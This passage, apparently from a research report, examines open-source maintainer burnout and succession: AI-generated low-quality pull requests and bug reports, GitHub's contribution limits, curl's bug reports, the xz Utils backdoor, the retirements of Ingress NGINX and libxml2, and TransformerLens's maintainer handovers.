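BurnRiSc uses public data and its code is public, so anyone can score a maintainer without asking them. *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022) warns that technology for monitoring workers' well-being can compromise their privacy and damage trust, even when the intentions are good. Sanko and colleagues withheld the names of the people and repositories they studied. They say a flag should lead contributors to reflect on how they feel, not trigger an evaluation by someone else. Contributors who expect to be judged may also hide the signs, for example by delaying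 commits until office hours.

Employers can already get something similar. Rootly, a company that makes software for handling outages, offers a free tool that gives each on-call engineer a risk score from 0 to 100. It can use after-hours activity on GitHub, along with incident records, Slack messages and short surveys. Rootly advises "immediate action" for scores of 75 or more. It suggests sensible responses, such as changing rotas or hiring more staff. But a manager could also use such a score to pass over a tired engineer for promotion, and a company could check a maintainer's public record before offering them a job. If scores were public, an attacker could also use them to find an exhausted maintainer to pressure.

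### When the key developers leave

Departures are easier to detect than burnout. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects to find out how often all the key developers leave and whether anyone replaces them. It estimated each developer's knowledge of each file from who created the file and how often each person changed it. The key developers were the smallest group who were main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of projects, this group was one person.

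The researchers treated a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. Testing this rule on past records showed that 18% of key developers had taken a break of more than a year and come back. By the one-year rule, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new key developer took over after the most recent loss. Only one person took over in 86% of the surviving projects, and in 64% the replacement arrived within a year.

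Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them smaller and less popular. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. Popularity may explain some of the difference from Avelino and colleagues' 16%, but the definitions probably matter too. Under Avelino and colleagues' rule, if the only developer stops and nobody else ever commits again, the project doesn't count as abandoned, because its last commit is also that developer's. Avelino and colleagues also removed projects explicitly labelled as unmaintained. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted a year without commits as departure even if the whole project had stopped. The 16% therefore probably underestimates the share of popular projects that lose their key developers.

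The studies' findings also conflict on whether younger or older projects are more likely to recover, so age is a poor predictor of recovery. In the first study, the surviving projects were younger than the others when they lost their key developers (a median of three years against four), while in the second they were older.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. More than half of those who gave a reason had been using the software, so the users who add to a maintainer's workload are also a source of replacements. Twelve said friendly, active owners or members had helped them. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and lack of access to the main repository (five). Some couldn't get access because the previous maintainers were absent, so maintainers have a good reason to give a trusted contributor access before leaving.

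## AI-generated contributions and the limits projects have set

A stranger who sends in a small fix may one day take over the project, so maintainers have a good reason to read what strangers submit. Until recently, they could assume that the stranger had put some work into the submission. A contributor had to find the faulty code, understand it and write something better, which discouraged most people who weren't serious. RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, argues that AI has broken this filter. A language model can write a plausible fix in minutes for someone who has never read the code. Maintainers often call the result "AI slop" when nobody has adequately checked it.

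Checking bug reports still takes time. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gave rough figures in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). A popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and some projects now get hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours to check, a hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or 20 to 80 weeks for a maintainer with ten hours a week to spare.

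Many bad reports take far less time than that to review. Marty Haught, who works on the Ruby language's package manager, told the technology publication LeadDev that 20 or 50 reports could take a full day, or about 10 to 25 minutes each. But reviewing reports used to take him perhaps 15 minutes a week in total, and many of the reports look valid at first glance.

The speed at which a maintainer can recognize junk matters as much as the amount that arrives. The maintainer in the queue example could handle 40 items a week and received 30. Suppose he also receives ten junk items a week, a quarter of the new total. If each takes as long to handle as an ordinary item, his backlog grows without limit. If he can dismiss each in a quarter of that time, all ten take no longer than two or three ordinary items, and his delays barely change.

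Some submissions are hard to dismiss quickly. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who work on open source, some of whom had received AI-generated screenshots of features that didn't exist. In one case, someone opened a nonsensical AI-generated issue, then submitted a pull request to "fix" it that deleted large blocks of code and broke the project.

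### A quarter of pull requests?

The Linux Foundation published a survey on generative AI in October 2026, which Carter (2026) summarizes for the foundation in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality and AI-generated, rising to 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors. On those larger projects, burnout had replaced code quality as maintainers' main concern, and 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

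Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* reports 234 respondents, including contributors as well as maintainers. It describes the larger projects' share as "low quality *or* AI-generated", which would include good work done with AI. Carter's description is probably right, since she leads the foundation's account of its own survey.

Nobody counted the pull requests, so a maintainer who closed five terrible ones last week may overestimate their share because they are easier to remember than the fifteen ordinary ones. Carter doesn't say how many of the 234 maintained large projects. If 50 did, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even in a random sample.

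Concern about burnout also doesn't show how common burnout is. Among developers in general, that concern may even have fallen. LeadDev reports that 26% of respondents to Intel's latest survey cited burnout as their top challenge, compared with 45% in its winter 2023–24 survey. This is weak evidence too, because Intel may have changed the question or reached different people.

In the Linux Foundation survey, 61% of contributors said they reviewed AI-assisted code line by line and tested it thoroughly before submitting it, and only 5% reported little or no review. These answers could be consistent with a quarter of pull requests being slop. If that 5% each sent six times as many pull requests as everyone else, they would account for 24% of the total. A simpler explanation is that people who submit slop rarely answer Linux Foundation surveys, or don't think of their work as slop.

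### Pull requests that maintainers labelled

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or on a label. They searched titles and labels because maintainers often rename or tag pull requests they consider junk. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors in just 76 repositories.

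The earliest case dates from July 2024. There were 13 cases in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 at the peak in May 2026. June and July had 327 and 335, so the monthly count may have levelled off, but the data end in July. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454 cases, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. Together they made up 42% of the total. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five cases.

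A typical flagged pull request was small, with one commit, two changed files and 37 changed lines. The medians for commits and files match those in a study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools. But maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older study. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Only 14% of authors disclosed upfront that they had used AI, and just under 2% admitted it after a maintainer asked.

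The researchers also read the discussions to find out why maintainers or their bots had flagged or closed each pull request. The table lists the most common reasons, and a pull request could have more than one.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
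| Changes had no value for the project | 92 | 0 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | 0 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 0 |
| Could not be built | 42 | 0 |

Of the 1,779 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues were able to read, 439, or about a quarter, were closed or flagged without a reason, although the researchers write that most were. Transformers and Click accounted for 339 of the 439. The researchers suspect fatigue, but a policy of not arguing with spammers could produce the same pattern. Where maintainers did give reasons, a program could have checked some of them, such as a failed build, but somebody who knows the project has to read a change to decide that it makes no sense.

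These numbers don't measure how common slop is. The search missed junk pull requests that maintainers closed without comment or labeled "invalid", and any that someone had already deleted. Seven more disappeared during the study. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound. But some of the labels may be wrong, because a beginner's clumsy code can look AI-generated. Part of the growth may also come from more people using the word "slop".

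Maintainers put the label on changes they have decided to reject, so the merge rate is low almost by definition, and 0.6% is not the success rate of AI-assisted contributions. The 14% also doesn't show how many people who use AI disclose it, because the sample leaves out those who disclosed it and had their work accepted.

The two sources give very different figures. If each of the 10,000 repositories had received only ten pull requests in May 2026, the 342 flagged pull requests would be about 0.3% of the total, compared with 25% in the survey. The count surely understates prevalence by a wide margin, and the survey could overstate it. Both suggest that the problem is worse in some projects than in others, so an average would be of limited use to any particular maintainer.

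### Better reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports almost every week. For years curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. According to LeadDev, Stenberg counted two AI slop reports in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025. His later figures imply that curl received a report about every two days in 2025, which would make the 37 roughly a fifth of that year's total. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 because the junk had become so intense.

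The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, one of his weekly e-mails, that obvious slop was less frequent than before the bounty ended. In April he said that curl had stopped getting AI slop security reports and was receiving more and more very good security reports, almost all made with the help of AI.

Ending the bounty probably helped by removing a motive for sending in junk reports. But Stenberg was already praising AI-assisted bug finding in October 2025, while the bounty was still running, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. The tools were also improving during this period, and in March curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling bug reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post. Because so much changed within a few months, the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect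 of any one change.

The better reports still took up much of Stenberg's time. Willison (2026), a developer who often writes about AI, quotes him on 3 April saying that he spent hours a day on them. On 26 May, in another post that Willison quotes, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. He added that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

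A good report can easily take longer to handle than a bad one. A maintainer can close obvious nonsense in minutes, but has to investigate a long, detailed and credible report and, if it is right, write a fix, test it, publish a warning and release a new version. Most of the credible reports still don't reveal a vulnerability. In the week that Stenberg describes in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Other reports in that period turned out to be ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. According to the daily.dev summary, the confirmed share is 15–16%.

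If Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report applies to curl, one report a day takes 14 to 56 hours a week. A lone maintainer with ten hours a week could fall behind on two reports. The number of real flaws grew too. In mid-April, curl had six vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. By October it had 22, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), and the project brought a release forward because one was rather significant.

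Good reports can overload a small team, but it is less clear whether they burn people out. Stenberg describes the demands of long hours and pressure. He doesn't say that he has become cynical or ineffective. Unlike dealing with slop, the work also makes software safer for millions of people. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, quoted by RedMonk, thinks volunteers are most likely to burn out when they spend time on something they don't love and it comes to nothing. Good reports don't waste maintainers' effort, though they can still take up all their evenings.

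### Limits on who can submit, and how much

Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). Someone who reaches the limit has to close one or get it merged before opening another. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards the limit, but drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

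The announcement includes praise from three projects but no before-and-after figures. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again, which is a benefit if dread of reviewing was part of the problem. In the August thread *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, developers of GRASS, software for analysing geographical data, discussed a limit of two or three open pull requests per user (Choinière, 2026).

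The data on flagged pull requests suggest that these limits will work better for some projects than for others. Transformers' 454 flagged pull requests came from 298 authors, so a limit of one per person would have cut them by about a third. Click's 291 came from 256 authors, so the same limit would have cut them by only about 12%. A per-person limit reduces repeat submissions but does little when many people open one pull request each. GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects.

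Some maintainers doubt that GitHub will go far enough. According to InfoQ (2026), GitHub let users generate issues with its AI assistant, Copilot, in May 2025 without giving maintainers a way to filter them. The article quotes Stefan Prodan, a maintainer of the deployment tool Flux CD, who thinks platforms have an incentive to inflate AI-generated contributions to impress shareholders. heise online's *AI Slop vs. Open Source* reports that the Linux Foundation raised $12.5 million from GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to help projects cope, mainly through work on security.

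A stricter approach is to refuse outside code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists some examples. The web browser Ladybird accepts pull requests only from its maintainers, though AI may not have been the only reason for this policy. The drawing tool tldraw reportedly closes outside pull requests automatically and directs people to issues or discussions. Inspect Evals has also restricted who may submit code. These rules save the most review time, but users still report bugs, and those still allowed to submit code have to write all the fixes. GitHub now lets projects restrict issues to collaborators too, which would keep the issue queue short but might prevent maintainers from learning about the worst bugs.

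Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue that the maintainers have already accepted. This looks like a better compromise for a small team, because the maintainer can turn down an unwanted idea after reading a paragraph, before anyone sends 500 lines of code. But the rule won't filter out people who pick an accepted issue and let an AI system do the rest. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue, and in some cases the author had taken one assigned to somebody else.

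### Disclosure and AI-assisted review

Most projects with a policy on AI haven't banned it. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% of projects had a policy that permitted AI-assisted contributions, 10% banned them, and the rest had no policy, though some planned one. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) analyses 281 policies, mainly from GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories, and finds that 48.8% require disclosure. The figure was 76% in the Linux Foundation survey, whose respondents may have come from projects with stricter rules.

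Disclosing AI use helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, but it doesn't reduce the number of contributions waiting for review, and maintainers can't easily enforce it. About one in five contributors in the survey never mention that they used AI. Disclosure is also risky for honest contributors if some maintainers reject work because of it. A rule that makes contributors responsible for testing their own work seems more useful because a reviewer can ask them to explain the change, although careless contributors can get that explanation from a language model too.

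In the survey, 77% of maintainers used AI themselves to help with reviews, for example to summarize a change or look for bugs. Help Net Security reports that AI users believe it cuts their review time by more than 40%. A 40% cut would let the maintainer in the queue example handle about 67 items a week instead of 40, more than enough to cover the extra junk. But the savings are self-reported, and about one in five users said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Maintainers of large projects mostly said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, so any savings had evidently not made up for the extra work.

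AI review also does not always reduce demand from outside. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg lists four AI tools that curl uses to examine its own code and adds that many other people are running all kinds of AI systems on it too. The browser extension Refined GitHub screens submissions with a bot that asks for a screenshot or video as proof of testing, which stops lazy submissions but not the fabricated screenshots that Afroz and colleagues describe.

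### What newcomers lose

Trusted-contributor lists save time because maintainers can concentrate on people whose work they know. Some projects require an existing contributor to vouch for a new one. GitHub plans to exempt people from its limits automatically if they have had a pull request merged, have an old enough account or belong to the right organization. A beginner may meet none of these conditions. Transformers already has a bot that flags warning signs such as a new account, and its AI policy forbids using generative AI for a first contribution.

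This may already be hurting beginners. According to Raskin and colleagues' summary, Afroz and colleagues examined 294 repositories and found that merge rates fell in 2025 as pull requests increased, and that one-time contributors fared worse relative to others. Their contributions may have got worse, or maintainers may have become less patient with strangers. Only 4% of people with flagged pull requests protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance that the labels were fair. But a shy beginner wrongly accused of using AI might well leave without protesting.

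The loss could take years to show because replacement maintainers often start out as users, as Avelino and colleagues found. AI could help, since 71% of maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey said it made contributing easier. However, 46% said newcomers now needed more guidance, which already overloaded maintainers would have to provide.

Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python projects, let anyone join and gave every member permission to change the code. It closed in 2026 after ten years. According to ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?*, Jazzband said a flood of AI-generated spam had made that model untenable. A project that admits only people with a good record is safer from spam, but a patient person with bad intentions can build up a good record too.

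## Case reports: xz Utils, Ingress NGINX and libxml2

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years building a good record on the compression tool xz Utils, then used that record to plant a backdoor. The case is famous for the backdoor, but it began like many others, with a tired maintainer accepting help. Ingress NGINX and libxml2 also depended on one or two overstretched people, though neither was sabotaged. In all three cases the maintainers explained themselves in public, mostly in dated messages, so the order of events is fairly easy to check.

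### xz Utils

Lasse Collin and others designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and Linux distributions widely adopted it. By 2021, Collin was the sole maintainer of xz Utils. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Russ Cox (2024) reconstructed what happened next from the project's mailing list and code history.

Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021 and several more over the following months. On 22 April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of these patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for his slowness, wrote that his "resources are too limited", and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest or didn't care, and that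 nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer.

Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest. He wrote that his ability to care had been limited "mostly due to longterm mental health issues" and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens answered on 21 June that he was sorry about Collin's health but that "the community desires more", and suggested handing over one of the two versions. On 29 June, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

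The handover then took about nine months. Collin added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organization in October 2022 and began sharing bug reports with him in November. By 30 December, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Collin published his last release before the attack on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan published his first on 18 March.

Jia Tan released xz Utils 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March, both with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power, and he warned the public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent.

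Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake, partly because many of the e-mail addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. If so, much of the user pressure on Collin was staged. The complaints were believable because the backlog was real and Collin had acknowledged the unanswered e-mails, which also made it easier to shame him into sharing control.

The xz case is weaker evidence that demanding users wear maintainers out. Collin described his health problems as long-term and did not attribute them to xz, and the surviving complaints start when he was already short of capacity. The complaints may have made things worse for him, but he didn't say so.

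The attack also gave Collin more work. According to his page *xz backdoor* (2024), GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. He reviewed the code, then published clean releases on 29 May, while receiving more e-mail than he had time to answer. In January 2025 he opened an account for donations.

### Ingress NGINX

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications on a group of machines, called a cluster. Ingress NGINX directs traffic from outside the cluster to the right application. Its developers wrote it early in the history of Kubernetes as an example of how to do this, and it became popular because it was flexible and didn't depend on any one cloud company. *Ingress NGINX* (2026), by two Kubernetes committees, cites research by the monitoring company Datadog that found about half of cloud native environments relied on Ingress NGINX. For years,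 one or two people developed it after work and at weekends.

Two of the maintainers, James Strong and Marco Ebert, explained how this happened on the podcast Open Source Ready (*Ep. #33, Retiring Ingress NGINX with James Strong & Marco Ebert*), recorded shortly before the retirement. When Strong took over about five years earlier, the project had four or five maintainers but no steady supply of contributors. People would write a feature they needed, see it released and leave. Other users came to depend on the feature, and when it broke or turned out to be insecure, they went to maintainers who hadn't written it. Ebert guesses that the official Kubernetes specification covered 5% or less of what Ingress NGINX could do. The maintainers had accepted the rest piece by piece, often from people who were happy to do the initial work.

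Strong looked for help in community meetings, e-mails, tweets and about ten conference talks. At one point the maintainers stopped accepting features and pull requests to repair their entirely manual release process. The appeals brought some help when Ebert joined in November 2023, and Strong credits Ebert's employer with giving him time for the project. But Ebert moved to another team a few months later and continued in his free time. In 2024 the maintainers announced that they would wind down Ingress NGINX and build a replacement, InGate. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), even this announcement brought no additional interest in helping with either project.

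Strong set out the plan in *Ingress NGINX Project Status Update* (20 March 2025). The maintainers would keep fixing bugs and security flaws but add no new features, and the move to InGate would take about two years. That same month, news broke of IngressNightmare, a group of serious flaws that researchers at the security company Wiz had found. The worst could let an outsider run code without logging in. Strong says he had to step away while the maintainers were working on the problem. He also had no energy left for InGate, which he expected to end the same way.

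On 12 November 2025, Kubernetes announced that maintenance of Ingress NGINX would stop in March 2026. Strong says the maintainers had wanted to give users a year. The same day, a user named Ayo started the mailing-list thread *ingress nginx EOL* (2025) to ask how to keep the security updates going. Benjamin Elder replied that the time to help had been "more than a year ago", because a project can't build enough trust in new maintainers at the last moment. Ayo objected that the notice in March had promised continued security fixes and hadn't mentioned an end to them. Both had a point, because the maintainers had asked for help for years, but someone who read only the notice would have expected a long and orderly transition.

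Another participant suggested paying the volunteers to work on it full time. Strong answered that it wasn't about money but about "time and energy" outside open source. An opinion piece quoted by Slashdot, a technology discussion site, still describes the project as another essential program that nobody pays for. A salary five years earlier might have given someone the time that Strong lacked. By November 2025 he wanted to stop, so the money would have had to attract someone else.

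Strong announced the last releases on 13 March 2026 in *Ingress-nginx final releases* (2026). Kubernetes made the code repository read-only on 24 March, according to ThreatCluster's *Diginomica Kubernetes Archives Ingress Nginx Amid Security Concerns*. Kubernetes archived InGate's repository the same day.

More maintainers might not have saved the software by then. The committees wrote in January that its design made further maintenance impossible "even if resources did materialize". Tabitha Sable, who co-chairs the Kubernetes security group, told TFiR that the underlying web server, nginx, was designed for one fully trusted administrator to control its settings. Ingress NGINX had to offer some of those settings safely to people who were only mostly trusted, which she considers impossible to do perfectly. Constant patching had kept it close to safe, but one or two volunteers couldn't keep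 that up. The committees were also trying to frighten users into moving, so they had a reason to say it couldn't be saved. Their claim is about 2026, and Strong thinks more help might have made a difference earlier.

Some companies did find engineers once their own customers were affected. Microsoft promised customers of one service critical security patches until November 2026 (*Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX*, 2025). The security company Chainguard offers its own patched copy of Ingress NGINX (*Fork Yeah*).

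### libxml2

Programs use libxml2 to read XML, a common format for structured data. In 2025 its only maintainer was Nick Wellnhofer, an unpaid volunteer. *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports*, a June 2025 article by the security company Socket, quotes him as saying he spent "several hours each week" on security reports, many of doubtful severity, which he considered unsustainable for a volunteer.

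Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and agree not to publish it for a set period, often 90 days, so that the maintainer can fix it before attackers learn of it. This embargo protects users, but it also gives an unpaid person a deadline set by someone else. The news site LWN describes one report from Positive Technologies, a security company that didn't use libxml2 and hadn't supplied a fix. The company could advertise its discovery, while Wellnhofer, if he followed custom, would spend hours fixing the bug, corresponding with the researcher and publishing a release, with almost no benefit to actual users.

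Wellnhofer stopped accepting embargoes on security reports. He would make them public immediately and treat them "like any other bug", to fix when he had time. He also added a warning to the project's README, quoted by OSnews, that the library was "badly tested" and that it was foolish to use it on untrusted data. He thought the companies relying on it were irresponsible. His policy removed the deadlines and the secrecy, but somebody still had to fix the bugs. Attackers could also read about a flaw as soon as everyone else, which put users at risk even though they had no say in the policy.

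Developers of PostgreSQL, a database that can use libxml2, discussed the news in Momjian's thread *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests* (2025). One of them, Álvaro Herrera, looked up the library's donations and found a contribution of $50 a month. He suggested that companies working with PostgreSQL might pay for more of Wellnhofer's time.

Wellnhofer also gave up a related library, libxslt. GNOME, the desktop software project, hosts both libraries. In *Security issues in libxslt*, a developer wrote on GNOME's forum that two more flaws had been reported since Wellnhofer left, with publication deadlines of 9 and 13 July. A third report followed, with a deadline of 9 August. Reports kept arriving after review capacity had fallen to roughly zero, much as in the queue model. Embargoes also made it harder to recruit help. Someone who tried to open the first two reports got an error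 page because only GNOME developers could read them.

Libxml2 later found new maintainers. When a video about its "abandonment" reached a PostgreSQL mailing list, Iván Chavero replied in *libxml2 video about its abandonment* that the project had two as of 9 December. They kept much of Wellnhofer's approach, in a friendlier tone. They handle security reports on a best-effort basis, ask users not to pressure them, and welcome anyone who urgently needs a fix to write one.

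### Exhaustion, understaffing and bad design

| | xz Utils | Ingress NGINX | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | One, then two, of whom one was the attacker | One or two for years | One, later two |
| Pay | None | None for Strong, some working time for Ebert at first | Small donations |
| Source of demand | Complaints about delays, probably staged | Users, departing contributors' features, security flaws | Security reports, some from companies that didn't use it |
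| Warning signs | Collin's messages of May and June 2022 | Years of appeals, a colleague's burnout, the 2024 plan to wind down | Wellnhofer's new policy and README |
| Outcome | Backdoor in two releases, then Collin's clean-up | Retired in March 2026 | New maintainers, no promise of quick fixes |

All three projects were understaffed, but the maintainers' own words support different conclusions about exhaustion. The clearest account comes from Ingress NGINX, where Strong says that a colleague who worked on the project on weekends alongside a full-time job "burnt out" and left after six months of discussing it. Strong himself nearly walked off the stage during the announcement in November and planned to take a couple of months off from open source. Neither man was given a burnout questionnaire, but both accounts come close to burnout in the strict sense.

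Collin reported poor mental health and limited capacity but didn't say that maintenance was the cause. Wellnhofer said that maintenance took too many hours, and he was obviously frustrated with companies. He may also have been exhausted, but his public reasons would make sense even if he was well rested and had simply decided that the arrangement was unfair.

At Ingress NGINX, responsibility for security flaws in so many clusters weighed on Strong. Hostility doesn't explain the exhaustion there either. He recalls no direct abuse over the retirement, and people at the conference kept asking whether he was all right. If other maintainers are like him, politer users would help less than the research on toxic comments might suggest.

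### Why failures are easier to find

The xz Utils case shows that an attacker can spend two years doing useful work to gain a maintainer's trust, and Ingress NGINX shows that even software used by half an industry can fail to attract enough help. But the three cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't establish how often tired maintainers hand projects over to attackers or how often appeals for help fail.

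Suppose 1,000 projects lose their only maintainer, and 900 pass to someone new while 100 collapse. If somebody writes about half of the collapses and one in a hundred of the handovers, readers will find 50 stories of collapse and nine of success. They might conclude that 85% of such projects fail, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, and the two studies of activity records suggest that the real failure rate may be much higher than 10%. Those studies are a better guide to frequency than case reports because they counted both recoveries and failures.

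Ingress NGINX had a successful handover of its own. Strong mentioned on the mailing list that the original maintainer had stepped down about five years earlier, and that he and others had kept the project going for five more years. Outsiders had little reason to write about the handover because the software kept working, and much of the public learned of the maintainers only when something broke. Ebert similarly says that the maintainers rarely learned who depended on Ingress NGINX until something broke.

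The known cases leave out both the helpful strangers who had no hidden motive and any attackers who haven't been caught. Freund caught the xz backdoor because it slowed down his logins, and a more efficient one might have gone unnoticed for years.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Plenty of maintainers apologize for slow replies and gladly accept help from competent strangers. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the xz attack, concludes that Jia Tan's broad involvement was hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, legitimate contributor. Allbery (2024) wrote on a security mailing list the day after the disclosure that nobody can be paranoid enough to catch every sign "and still function in society". A maintainer who suspected every helpful newcomer would turn away many more genuine successors than attackers, and would keep working alone.

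## TransformerLens and other interpretability libraries

TransformerLens is a Python library for mechanistic interpretability, which means using a trained model's internal numbers to work out what procedure it has learned. It has changed maintainers three times in about four years without a crisis. Its history is therefore less well known than that of xz Utils, but it is probably more typical of how safety research tools survive.

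A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. TransformerLens lets a researcher save, edit, remove or replace any of these while the model runs. One use is activation patching. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher can copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the model then outputs "Paris", those activations carried information about the place.

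Many beginners use TransformerLens because a widely used set of interpretability exercises is written for it. The package had about 19,350 downloads a week in May 2026, according to depscope's *transformer-lens* page. Automated testing systems also download packages, so it probably has far fewer users than that.

### Three handovers

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left the AI company Anthropic and tried independent research. He explains in the README that there was plenty of good public software for running and training models, but very little for examining their internals. Joseph Bloom was maintaining the library by version 1.4.0.

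At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer introduces himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience who had become more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months. He started part time in April and hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year, but he doesn't mention who would pay for that.

Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) attributes the change to Meyer "needing to take a step back". It gives no reason for this, and it would be wrong to count this as a case of burnout. Meyer stayed involved and helped Larson finish the new version, and the README still named both men as maintainers in June. BurnRiSc couldn't have shown whether Meyer was burned out, because neither man had the three years of history it required.

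Larson had worked with Meyer on other projects. He followed Meyer's work on the library from the summer of 2025 and began contributing that autumn, so he had some months of practice before he took charge. Lasse Collin, by contrast, knew Jia Tan only through messages and code. Handing a project to a former colleague is much safer, but the maintainer needs to have a capable one with time to spare.

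Meyer and Larson are both software engineers, not researchers. This may help the project last, since the people who stopped contributing to Astropy had often graduated, changed field or left academia. But Meyer thought he needed to talk to a lot of users because he had no research background. He had spoken to about a dozen by the time of his announcement and invited everyone else to make an appointment. Larson also tells readers that his calendar is always open, even though users download the library thousands of times a week.

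### The backlog and the requests

When Meyer took over, many pull requests had gone unanswered for a long time. In his first month, he and other contributors responded to all of them and merged around 30, from about 20 people. The issue tracker was still full of unaddressed issues. He planned to sort through those next and expected both queues to stay up to date afterwards.

An undated copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats*, probably from 2024 or early 2025, covers 38 of the project's issues and 102 of its pull requests. The pull requests took an average of 16 days to close. Issues from the most recent year took an average of 20 days, but including the four older issues raises the average to about two months. These averages exclude anything still open, so they understate how long some people waited.

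Meyer opened 43 of the 102 pull requests, while the next most active person opened five. Some of his were for new releases or automated tests, necessary work that users rarely ask for. Bloom had found a new maintainer, but the project still depended mainly on one person.

Users most often wanted support for more models. Meyer called missing models one of the most common complaints he heard, and predicted that the problem would "grow exponentially" as developers released new ones. Larson confirms that support fell behind and that the number of open issues requesting particular models kept growing.

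Adding OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to TransformerLens took about a year and a half. Ecosyste.ms lists a pull request to add it in autumn 2024, and the developers merged a reworked version around March 2026, according to the change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the project's repository from early September 2026. They had first corrected the model's type of normalization and its treatment of the token that marks the start of a text, then made many fixes to formatting and type checks. Part of the delay may have come from the contributors, or from the redesign under way at the same time.

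There is no sign of hostile users. Neither Meyer nor Larson mentions any, and both thank contributors warmly. The titles in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* and in older copies of that list are bug reports, questions and proposals, and one request for fine-tuned models begins with "Please". But titles are weak evidence, since the AngularJS user who complained about waiting two years could have given the complaint a polite title. The sample is also small. If 0.76% of conversations were toxic, as Rahman and colleagues found across GitHub, a set of 38 issues would have about a 75% chance of containing no toxic ones.

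### One implementation for every model

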